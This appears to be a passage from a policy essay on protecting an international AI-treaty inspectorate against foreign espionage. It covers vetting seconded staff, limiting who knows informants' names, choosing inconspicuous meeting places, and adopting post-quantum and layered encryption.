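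Seconded staff are the hardest problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, representatives of certain signatory countries would staff the technical body that verifies compliance. A security clearance from the lending government does not protect the inspectorate from that government. The inspectorate should ask for several candidates for each post, interview them itself and keep those it selects away from files about their own country. This last rule would make inspections worse, though, because many of the people who understand American and Chinese AI laboratories best are American or Chinese.

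Keeping few informants' names is cheaper and probably more effective. Suppose each employee has a one in 200 chance of working for a foreign service, another invented figure. The chance that at least one spy can see an informant's name is then about 26% if 60 employees have access to it, and 2% if four do. The inspectorate often doesn't need the name, because it can test a report about a hidden data centre by checking electricity use or visiting the site.

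Meetings elsewhere protect informants only if the journey looks ordinary. An engineer from Shenzhen who flies to a small Alpine town for one night may attract more attention than one who attends a large trade fair. The inspectorate should let informants suggest where to meet and should never pay for their tickets from an account in its own name.

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers. Some widely used browsers and messaging apps have adopted post-quantum methods.

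An inspectorate should use the new encryption standards from its first day, because changing the encryption later doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. A foreign intelligence service with an antenna or a cable tap can record encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them. The date of last month's inspection will hardly matter by then, but exposing an informant's name may still be dangerous in twenty years.

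The inspectorate also shouldn't rely on a single encryption method, since someone may find weaknesses in the new standards too. It can encrypt its most sensitive messages with two unrelated methods, so a spy has to break both, and buy equipment that lets it replace either one quickly. The OPCW agreement gives the organisation the right to use codes. An AI inspectorate's agreement should let it choose its own encryption and equipment without the host's approval. Even with these protections, an informant's name is safest on paper in a locked room, or not recorded at all.
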